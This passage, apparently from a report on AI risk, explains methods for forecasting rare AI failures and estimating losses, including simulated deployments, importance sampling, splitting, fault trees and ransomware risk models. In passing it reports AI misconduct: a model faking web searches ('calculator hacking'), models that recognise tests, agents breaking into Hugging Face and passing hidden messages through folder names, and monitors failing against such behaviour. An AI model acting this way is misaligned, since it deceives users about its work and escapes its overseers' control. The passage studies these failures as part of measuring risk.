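Attackers are harder to forecast because they react to the model. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 queries succeeds 1.7% of the time, but an attacker who finds that query and sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of at least one success. If the attacker publishes the query, it becomes common and the original forecast no longer applies. Attackers can also optimise their prompts against the model, as the algorithm did in the password experiment, and so create the kind of group of prompts that an ordinary test set lacks.

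Developers should therefore state which population of queries the forecast applies to, and update the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest p in live traffic and using the fitted line to estimate how much longer the deployment can safely continue. This would reveal gradual changes, but an attack could still succeed before the monitoring showed a higher risk.

### Forecasts compared with rates after release

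*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, compares predicted and observed failure rates. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted failures such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

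This method counts failures instead of extrapolating to rarer ones. It also reduces the risk, present with any test set, that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

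The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of failure before looking at the observed rates, although they had updated their method after its release. Predictions for GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5,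 so changes in what users asked mattered less. But these were successive models in the same product, so the result may not hold for a model that attracts very different uses.

The simulation was more accurate than assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. The simulation is still useful because developers most need a warning when a rate is about to change, but the high correlation between predicted and observed rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) overstates its value. Some failures are far more common than others, so even a forecast that repeated the old rates could have a high correlation.

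Outside researchers can try the same approach without OpenAI's data. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic.

None of this validates forecasts of the rarest failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. Extrapolation could in principle extend the simulation to such failures, but no developer appears to have published both a worst-query forecast and what happened after release.

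### Long agent runs

A query and its answer are a natural unit for a chatbot. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in response to one instruction, and whether it causes harm can depend on files, websites and other agents that the instruction doesn't mention.

One option is to define p as the probability that a whole run on a given task ends in failure. Schwarzer and Niekum did something similar in the grid experiment, where the risk score covered the agent's performance on an entire layout, but their grid was simple enough that they could calculate the score exactly. If a real task takes ten hours, estimating p by running 1,000 test tasks 100 times each would take a million agent-hours, and most tasks with a p below 1% would still show no failures.

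Treating each action as a separate trial gives more data. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm and actions are independent, a run of 300 actions has about a 3% chance of causing harm. However, an agent's actions are rarely independent. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent's risk depended on what other agents had posted on the message board, and a probability measured by running each task in isolation would not have reflected this.

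Realistic tests of agents can also cause the harm they are meant to predict, as the hacking incidents of 2026 showed. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the responses of an agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. With all of these, another model trying to identify the real run picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them.

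The original run helps the simulator less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is also when a new kind of failure seems most likely. For example, a simulator that invents plausible responses from past records could not have reproduced the unknown flaw in Artifactory that let OpenAI's agents get online.

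## Measuring very small failure probabilities by making failures more common

Forecasts of failures in deployment depend on accurate failure probabilities for individual queries, which are expensive to measure by counting when failures are rare. The random error in a count of k failures is about √k, so a developer has to see about 100 failures to measure a rate to within 10%. For a failure probability of p and a relative error of e, the number of runs needed is about:

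n = 1 / (p × e²)

This gives ten million runs for a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, the same number *SCARCE* calculates, and 100 billion runs for a failure that happens once in a billion.

Researchers can reduce the compute needed to measure a rare failure by making it more common, measuring its new rate, and using that to estimate the rate in the original model. Most methods for doing this require the model's weights or its full token probabilities. Developers have these for their own models, but outsiders usually have them only for open models.

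### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the developer samples answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, which statisticians call the *proposal*. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give the same answer:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n sampled answers, and h is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. P and Q are that answer's probabilities under the original model and the proposal, respectively. The developer can calculate both from the models' token probabilities.

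Suppose the database firm wants to know how often its agent deletes a live table during one particular task. The true probability is 1 in 100,000, and the proposal deletes the table in 10% of runs. Deletions are 10,000 times rarer under the original model, so each one gets a weight of 0.0001. If 1,000 runs of the proposal produce 100 deletions, the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The error is about 10%, and matching it with the original model would take about ten million runs. In practice the reduction in runs is smaller, because weights vary between answers and a few large ones can dominate the estimate.

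The method can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the agent can lose the table by overwriting it as well as by deleting it, and overwrites happen in 4 of every 100,000 runs, which brings the true failure rate to 5 in 100,000. The proposal makes deletions common but overwrites the table only once in 100,000 runs, so 1,000 runs of the proposal have a 99% chance of containing no overwrites. The estimate would then still be about 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000.

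In the other 1% of cases, a single overwrite gets a weight of four and raises the estimate to about 400 in 100,000. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the right answer over many repetitions. But a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get a figure that looks precise but is five times too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem *under-coverage* in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Reichherzer and colleagues encountered it when they used increasingly extreme proposals to estimate 35 failure rates. At one setting, the median error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At the previous setting, a single answer had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that failure rate, and that answer didn't appear in the new batch.

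### Splitting

*Splitting*, which engineers also call *subset simulation*, divides the path to a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage)

Five stages that each have a probability of 10% give 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* puts the cost at about 20,000 samples per stage, or 100,000 in total, compared with ten million for direct sampling. The procedure has four steps:

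1. Sample a set of answers and score each one by how close it is to a failure.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of scores exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Refill the set by copying the survivors and changing the copies at random, accepting only changes that keep the score above the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the level that counts as a failure.

Splitting requires a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failure. Structural engineers can use the stress on a beam, but many AI failures are all or nothing, such as an agent deleting important data. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score would be the probability that an unfinished run goes on to fail. At the start of the run, that is the probability the developer is trying to estimate.

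A badly placed threshold can also bias the result. *SCARCE* used standard splitting to estimate how often small changes to an image made a model misread a handwritten digit. The estimates averaged 0.96%, but the true figure was 0.40%.

### Single tokens in small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed this problem for language models and called it *low probability estimation*. They asked how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or word fragment). The model always picked its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

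The researchers used three tiny transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each combination of model and input type, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

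Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the target token and reweighted them. The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't require finding any such input. The better extrapolation method splits the model's final internal state for each input into two parts, then combines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, some of which may produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

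Both forms of importance sampling were more accurate than activation extrapolation on average. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a developer couldn't make this adjustment, because they would be trying to estimate those true probabilities in the first place. It also finds that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, because the search never finds an input that produces them.

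Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search could also fail to find misbehavior that occurs only in response to an obscure trigger, which is why Wu and Hilton still want better methods that don't depend on finding examples.

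*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a method for the same test that applies splitting to the model's final internal state instead of its input. It scores each state by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its closest rival. This reduces the problem of zero estimates. But the method samples states from a fitted distribution, so it can be badly wrong if that distribution has the wrong tail. Some of its estimates for hexadecimal inputs were far too low for this reason. The method was generally more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted for more, because it tends to overestimate.

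### Whole answers from larger models

Developers care more about failures that involve a whole answer, because a single token is easy to recognise and block. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to whole-answer failures, using 313 harmful requests and five open models. A model's most likely answer poorly predicts what it will do when asked repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

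The researchers built the proposal distribution by altering the model's internal activations, which requires access to the model's weights. They tried several versions on a subset of the requests and kept the one they expected to give the most stable importance weights. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

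The evidence for the method is weak at such small probabilities. A one-in-10,000 failure appears about once in 10,000 samples, and a count of one is consistent with a true rate more than five times higher or nearly 40 times lower. The comparison also left out requests that produced no failures in the direct count. The comparison therefore supports the method best for probabilities of about one in 1,000 or more, where direct sampling is still practical.

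Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. They built the proposal by training a copy of the model to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Unlike the previous method, theirs needs no examples of the failure, but it needs a smooth signal to guide the training towards the failure. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters.

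For one family of events, which depended on particular tokens appearing in the output and had probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even including training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such rare events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. If the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from one in 63 million to one in 16 billion. This is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but not to check whether a new safeguard has halved the rate. These events were also chosen because they were easy to verify, and harmful behaviour by an agent would be much harder to score.

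*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses *Markov-chain sampling* instead. Its method changes an answer a piece at a time and tends to accept changes that raise a score, so the answers gradually become more unusual. Yang and colleagues report that this approach found no events rarer than about one in 100,000, because small changes seldom lead to an isolated kind of failure. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

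*SCARCE* applies splitting to *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. It scores each answer using the internal state of Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies unsafe text, so unlike most of these methods it needs only the target model's text. Its estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so failures weren't especially rare among attackers. *SCARCE* got low failure rates by multiplying by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000, which doesn't show that the method works for a failure that is rare for every user.

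### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Developers often have a version of their model that has had less safety training and fails more often. *Logit-path extrapolation* (2026) uses this version to estimate the failure rate of the safer one. It blends the two models' token scores in different proportions, which gives a series of models between them. Analysts measure the failure rates of the blends that fail often, plot the logarithm of the rate against the safer model's share of the blend, and extend a straight line to the safer model.

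Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that had produced no failures in 100 runs. They matched the performance of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. However, the task was to distinguish requests that would produce at least one failure in 100,000 runs from those that would produce none. A method can rank requests well and still get their failure rates wrong. The straight line is only an observed pattern and might not hold for other models.

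Reichherzer and colleagues developed a related method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), which takes its measurements at a single point on such a line. It requires the full token probabilities from a model before and after a round of safety fine-tuning. A number, α, gives the position on the line. The fine-tuned model is at −1, the earlier model is at 0, and values above 0 continue in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning, where failures are more common.

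The first step is to choose where on the line to measure. If α is too low, there are too few failures to count. If it is too high, nearly every run fails, and the curve flattens out because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. Reichherzer and colleagues find a suitable point by measuring how far the model's answers have shifted from the earlier model's at each α. This takes extra runs, but nobody has to judge whether the answers are failures.

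In their secret-token example, they chose α = 4.5. Of 1,024 runs there, 124 failed, a rate of 12.1%. To extrapolate from this one point, they also need the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is:

s = Σ [p(y) / P] × (rate of change of ln p(y) with α)

The sum runs over the failing answers y, with p(y) the probability of each and P their total. The term in square brackets is the share of failures that take the form y. The slope is therefore an average over failures, and the 124 sampled failures are enough to estimate it. For each one, the two models' token probabilities show how quickly it becomes more likely as α rises. The estimated failure rate at any lower point, β, is then:

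P(β) = P(α) × e^(−s × (α − β))

Suppose the average slope is 1.8, an illustrative value. The earlier model is 4.5 steps away, so its estimated failure rate is 12.1% × e^(−8.1), or about 1 in 27,000. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so its estimated rate is about 1 in 165,000, roughly a sixth of the earlier model's. The long extrapolation magnifies any error in the slope. If the true slope were 2.0, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be a third of the estimate.

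Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Some of the failure rates were as low as a few in 100,000. On short pieces of code, the method's typical error was a factor of 1.36. Importance sampling did slightly better, with a typical error of 1.19, but needed about four times as many judged answers. With the same number of judged answers, fitting a line to four points, as in logit-path extrapolation, gave a typical error of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for the single-point method.

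The results were more mixed on complete functions, where a failure can take several forms. The table shows five of the 12 cases. Estimates are given relative to the direct count, so 1 is an exact match. The last column shows how many of the failing programs in that count also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Direct count | ALE estimate ÷ count | Importance sampling ÷ count | Failures also seen when amplified |
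|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in 175,104 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 5 in 50,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 12% |
| 20 in 5,120 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 29 in 150,016 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

The first two rows show both errors from the database example. In the first, importance sampling missed every form of failure that mattered, and even the top of its 95% interval was 50 times too low. In the second, one rare failure had most of the importance weight and made the estimate 11 times too high. Importance sampling was more accurate when amplification reproduced nearly all the failures. A developer can't know which situation applies without the direct count these methods are meant to replace, though a large gap between the two estimates is a warning.

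ALE's estimates also depend heavily on the value of α at which failures are measured. In a separate test of 35 failure rates, measuring one unit of α higher left only six estimates within a factor of three. The method gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified runs fail. This happened in one further case, where it would otherwise have overestimated the two models' rates by factors of about 11 and 71. The researchers added this rule after measuring the true rates for that case, so it still needs testing on new cases. All of the evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces of code, and there are many more chances for the line to curve in a long agent run.

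### When the judge makes more errors than the model

All of these methods require the developer to define the failure in advance. For example, before the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could have used them to estimate how often agents would pass messages through folder names unless they had already thought of that possibility. The developer also needs a *judge*, usually a test program or another language model, to decide which answers are failures.

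The judge's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 runs, and its judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. The table shows the expected result of a million runs.

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 9 |
| Good answers | 999,990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,009 |

The judge flags about one answer in 1,000, which is 100 times the true failure rate. If the developer fixed the model so that it never failed, the number of flags would fall only from 1,009 to 1,000, a difference too small to distinguish from chance variation. Reichherzer and colleagues note that OpenAI checked o1's answers to 100,000 prompts for deception using a monitor, which flagged 0.17% of them. If that monitor wrongly flagged one honest answer in 1,000, more than half of those flags would be false alarms.

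*SCARCE* includes a correction for this problem:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really are failures, and *recall* is the share of failures that the judge flags. In the example, precision is 0.9% and recall is 90%, so the formula turns 1,009 flags per million back into 10 failures per million. But precision depends on how common failures are. If the developer measured it on a test set where half the answers were failures, it would be 99.9%, and using that figure would give 1,120 failures per million, 112 times the true number. Recall can also change if the failures take a different form. *SCARCE* applied a correction from one style of jailbreak to another and found an error of about 42%, compared with 2.9% after recalculating the correction.

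People can also read all 1,009 flagged answers by hand, which would remove the false alarms but wouldn't reveal the failure that the judge missed. Amplification makes checking easier, because a batch of 1,024 runs with 124 failures would contain about one false alarm. One false alarm hardly changes the slope in ALE, but it can ruin an importance sampling estimate. Good answers are slightly more common under the original model than under the proposal, so a good answer that the judge flags by mistake gets a weight of about 1.1. That alone adds about 1 in 900 to an estimate that should be 1 in 100,000.

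Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem in their direct counts. One of their tests checks whether a program loads a file in a way that could let an attacker run code. The test flagged five programs in 50,000 for one version of the model and eight in 100,000 for another, which are the second and third rows of the earlier table. All 13 used the safe loading method but failed the test because they didn't handle the error that a malicious file caused. For the first version, ALE's estimate was within 14% of the direct count, although none of the counted programs had the vulnerability that the test was meant to detect.

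## Building a catastrophe model without a loss history

To estimate losses from an AI model's failure rate, an analyst also needs to know who uses the model, what a failure can damage and who pays for the damage. Insurers combine this kind of information in catastrophe models, which many adopted after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. These models are useful for disasters too rare for past claims to be a good guide.

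### How insurers model a hurricane

An insurer starts with a list of the properties it covers, including the location, construction and value of each. According to Clark and colleagues, the model then has four parts:

1. The *event catalogue* is a large set of simulated storms, each with a landfall point, a peak wind speed, a size and a yearly rate.
2. *Intensity formulas* give the wind speed at each property in each storm.
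3. *Damage functions* convert the wind speed into repair costs, as a share of the property's value.
4. The *financial module* applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance to find what the insurer pays.

Suppose a simulated storm brings 200 km/h winds to a $400,000 house, and the damage function estimates repairs at 20% of the house's value for that wind speed. The repairs cost $80,000, and the insurer pays $70,000 after a $10,000 deductible. The model repeats this calculation for every house in every storm. Similar houses can suffer very different damage in the same wind, so real models use a range of damage instead of a single percentage.

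The last step is to combine the storms into an exceedance curve. Real catalogues are very large, but three storms are enough to show the calculation.

| Storm | Yearly rate | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | $20 million |
| B | 0.01 | $90 million |
| C | 0.002 | $400 million |

To find the chance that the year's largest loss exceeds x, add up the rates of all storms that cost more than x. If the total is r(x), then:

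P(largest loss > x) = 1 − e^(−r(x))

Storms B and C both cost more than $50 million, and their rates add up to 0.012, so the chance of a loss above $50 million is about 1.2% a year. Multiplying each loss by its rate and adding the results gives an expected loss of $2.7 million a year.

An insurer can make this calculation for a town where it has never paid a hurricane claim, because each part of the model has its own source of data and none requires loss records from the town. Storm rates come from government records that cover whole regions, and wind formulas come from decades of meteorology. Modellers adjust the damage functions using claims data that insurers have shared for a few places, such as Florida.

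The parts still vary in quality. Clark and colleagues note that a model has thousands of damage functions for different kinds of building, most of them based on expert judgement. Errors in the parts also multiply. If three factors are each uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3. If all three are wrong by that much in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of eight.

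An event missing from the catalogue adds nothing to the estimate, however good the model's other parts are. The 1994 Northridge earthquake, for example, happened on a California fault that nobody had documented.

Models of terrorist attacks may be a closer comparison for the misuse of AI, because people cause both kinds of event deliberately. Engineers understand bomb blasts well enough to estimate the damage a given bomb would do to a given building. But there is little data for predicting how often attacks will happen, and past attacks may be a poor guide because terrorists try to surprise their targets. Modellers therefore rely on counterterrorism experts to estimate the rates.

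### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers also needed to estimate the rate of accidents that hadn't happened. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of two methods for this. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches forward, depending on whether each safeguard works. A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

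Suppose the database firm's agents try to delete a customer's live data twice a year. A permission check, a monitor that reviews the agents' commands, and a backup could each prevent a permanent loss. The event tree has a branch for each of these safeguards, and only the path where all three fail ends in a permanent loss.

The firm can use a fault tree to estimate how often each safeguard fails. The backup might fail because it never ran (2%), because the agent deleted it (3%) or because the restored files are corrupt (5%). Any one of these is enough, so engineers join them with an OR gate. If they are independent, the backup fails with this probability:

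1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. If the other two safeguards also fail 10% of the time, the firm should expect this many permanent losses a year:

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002

That is one loss in 500 years, but the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An agent that obtains an administrator's password might pass the permission check and delete the backup too. A careful fault tree would show this password as a cause of both failures. For shared causes that nobody has identified, engineers often assume that some fraction β of each safeguard's failure probability comes from a cause that disables all of them. With f initiating events a year and three safeguards that each fail with probability q, the rate of severe events is:

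f × [βq + (1 − βq) × ((1 − β)q)³]

The term βq is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the rest is the chance that the three safeguards fail separately. If a tenth of each safeguard's failure probability comes from the shared cause, the firm should expect about 0.021 permanent losses a year, almost 11 times as many as before.

| Common-cause share (β) | Severe events a year | Average time between them |
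|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1% | 0.004 | 250 years |
| 10% | 0.021 | 47 years |
| 50% | 0.10 | 10 years |

Adding safeguards barely helps once a common cause makes up most of the risk. When the common-cause share, β, is 10%, adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness lowers the rate only from 0.021 to 0.020. Halving β to 5% lowers it to 0.012.

AI safeguards probably share many causes of failure, especially when one AI model monitors another. For example, the monitors that would have missed Claude Mythos 5's break-in would have shared the model's mistaken belief that its environment was simulated.

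A developer can look for this problem by testing all the safeguards on the same attempts. In 1,000 attempts, all three should fail together about once if their failures are independent, and about 11 times if β is 10%. Testing each safeguard separately would show a 10% failure rate either way.

### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

Murray and colleagues apply similar reasoning to harm from AI misuse. Their method has six steps:

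1. Choose scenarios that represent a wider field of risk.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each quantity would change at different scores.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, carrying their uncertainty through to the result.

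*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In its most detailed example, gangs of about ten people use ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees, encrypting the firms' files and demanding payment. The table shows the estimates without AI.

| Input | Best estimate |
|---|---|
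| Gangs | 10 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | about $0.8 million |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million |

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network, collecting data and encrypting files, given that the previous step succeeded. The damage is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. These figures come from security firms' surveys and reports, which often disagree. One firm's figure for the average ransom was about four times another's.

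The paper checks its ransom estimate against a total that it didn't use as an input. If all of the roughly 3,000 people who carry out such attacks earned as much as those in the model, victims would pay about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. This agreement is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the totals could be close because errors in the inputs cancel out.

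To estimate the effect of AI, nine cybersecurity experts judged how the inputs would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make such estimates while playing five different experts. The simulated experts' answers gave these ranges for yearly damage:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
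|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that saturates both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million and the earlier $102 million are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes almost no difference. The $102 million is a product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is probably much higher. The paper compares averages instead, and finds that the best models of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

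In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the original estimates without AI. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction is an artefact of the narrower ranges.

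The human experts expected AI to increase ransomware damage much more than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The human experts assessed only this scenario, so the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight come from simulated experts. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also going out of date quickly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only nine months after the simulations.

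Some of the links between benchmarks and inputs are weak. Neither benchmark tests social engineering or negotiation, so the model uses Cybench scores to estimate ransom sizes, although the paper says the two are probably not closely related. The model also leaves out new defences and assumes that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards, so its estimates will be too high if defences or safeguards improve. But the nine scenarios cover only some of the possible attacks, so adding up their estimates would give too low a total.

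A more basic problem is that the method starts from existing harm, and many of the catastrophes that worry regulators most have never happened. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. Analysts would have to estimate the number of future attempts directly, with no record to start from.

### Bayesian networks and risk bands

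The ransomware model is a simple example of a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. Each quantity has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. These networks can represent common causes directly.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the database firm's agent is skilled at evading safeguards. Each safeguard fails 40% of the time against a skilled agent and 2.5% of the time against an unskilled one, which still averages 10%. The chance that all three fail is:

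0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ ≈ 1.3%

With two attempted deletions a year, the firm should expect about 0.026 permanent losses a year, 13 times as many as if the safeguards were independent. The firm can also use the network to revise the estimate as evidence arrives. If the permission check fails, the chance that the agent is skilled rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance that the monitor will fail too rises from 10% to 32.5%. If tests establish that the agent is skilled, the expected number of permanent losses rises to 0.13 a year.

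*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable, with phishing as the case study. AI can make phishing emails more convincing and let criminals send more of them, but it can also help defenders detect them. A network can include both effects, whereas the ransomware model covers only the attackers in detail. The aim is to define a probability of harm at which a developer would have to take a step such as pausing deployment or submitting to an audit.

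This flexibility requires estimating many probabilities. A yes-or-no outcome with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to representing attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

Assuming that a risk model's inputs are independent makes the model simpler but can seriously distort it. Most current AI risk models make this assumption because five inputs have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten inputs have 45, according to a workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues. They consider the assumption rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The ransomware model partly addresses the problem by making several steps depend on the same benchmark score.

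Wisakanto and colleagues put more effort into finding hazards than into estimating exact probabilities. Their framework, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), guides assessors through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They consider harm from incompetence as well as from competence. For each harmful scenario, the suggested calculation is:

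P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors place the likelihood in a broad band and combine it with the severity to give one of ten risk levels. If the three probabilities were 50%, 10% and 1%, for example, their product would be 1 in 2,000, which assessors would report only to roughly the nearest order of magnitude. Bands avoid false precision, but an insurer couldn't set a premium from a band that covers a tenfold range. The framework is therefore more useful for building the event catalogue than for estimating the rates in it.

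### Which parts have data

Each part of a hurricane model has a counterpart for AI, but the quality of the data differs greatly.

| Part | AI counterpart | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Event catalogue | How often severe failures and attacks begin | Very little |
| Intensity | How capable the system is and how far a failure spreads | Many benchmark scores, but no measured link to real attacks |
| Insured properties | Which firms use which models, and with what access | Scattered among developers, software vendors and customers |
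| Damage functions | What a failure costs each firm | Surveys and claims for cyberattacks, but little for new kinds of failure |
| Financial terms | Limits and exclusions | Exact limits, but largely untested AI wording |

Event rates are the weakest part of the model, as they are for terrorism. Attackers rarely publish anything about their work, and what they reveal is mostly about their successes. Accident rates may be easier to estimate, because developers can measure failure probabilities in their own models and log precursors in deployment. They could combine this data with records of which customers give agents access to critical systems.

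Controlled studies could also improve estimates of the link between capability and harm by comparing how well people carry out an attack with and without AI. Such studies are expensive, and nobody could run a realistic one on espionage by a major state. Even a good study would measure only the AI models available at the time.

### When many customers share one model

The $102 million estimate for ransomware comes from 128 successful attacks a year. If these attacks are independent and equally costly, a year's damage has only a 1% chance of exceeding about $124 million. If instead a single flaw let criminals attack 1,280 firms at once, about once every ten years, the expected damage would still be $102 million a year, but most years would cost nothing and an occasional year would cost over $1 billion.

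Insurers limit how much they can lose in a single hurricane by covering houses in different regions, but firms on different continents can depend on the same AI model. The closest evidence on this kind of shared dependence comes from ordinary software.

In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the crash cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss.

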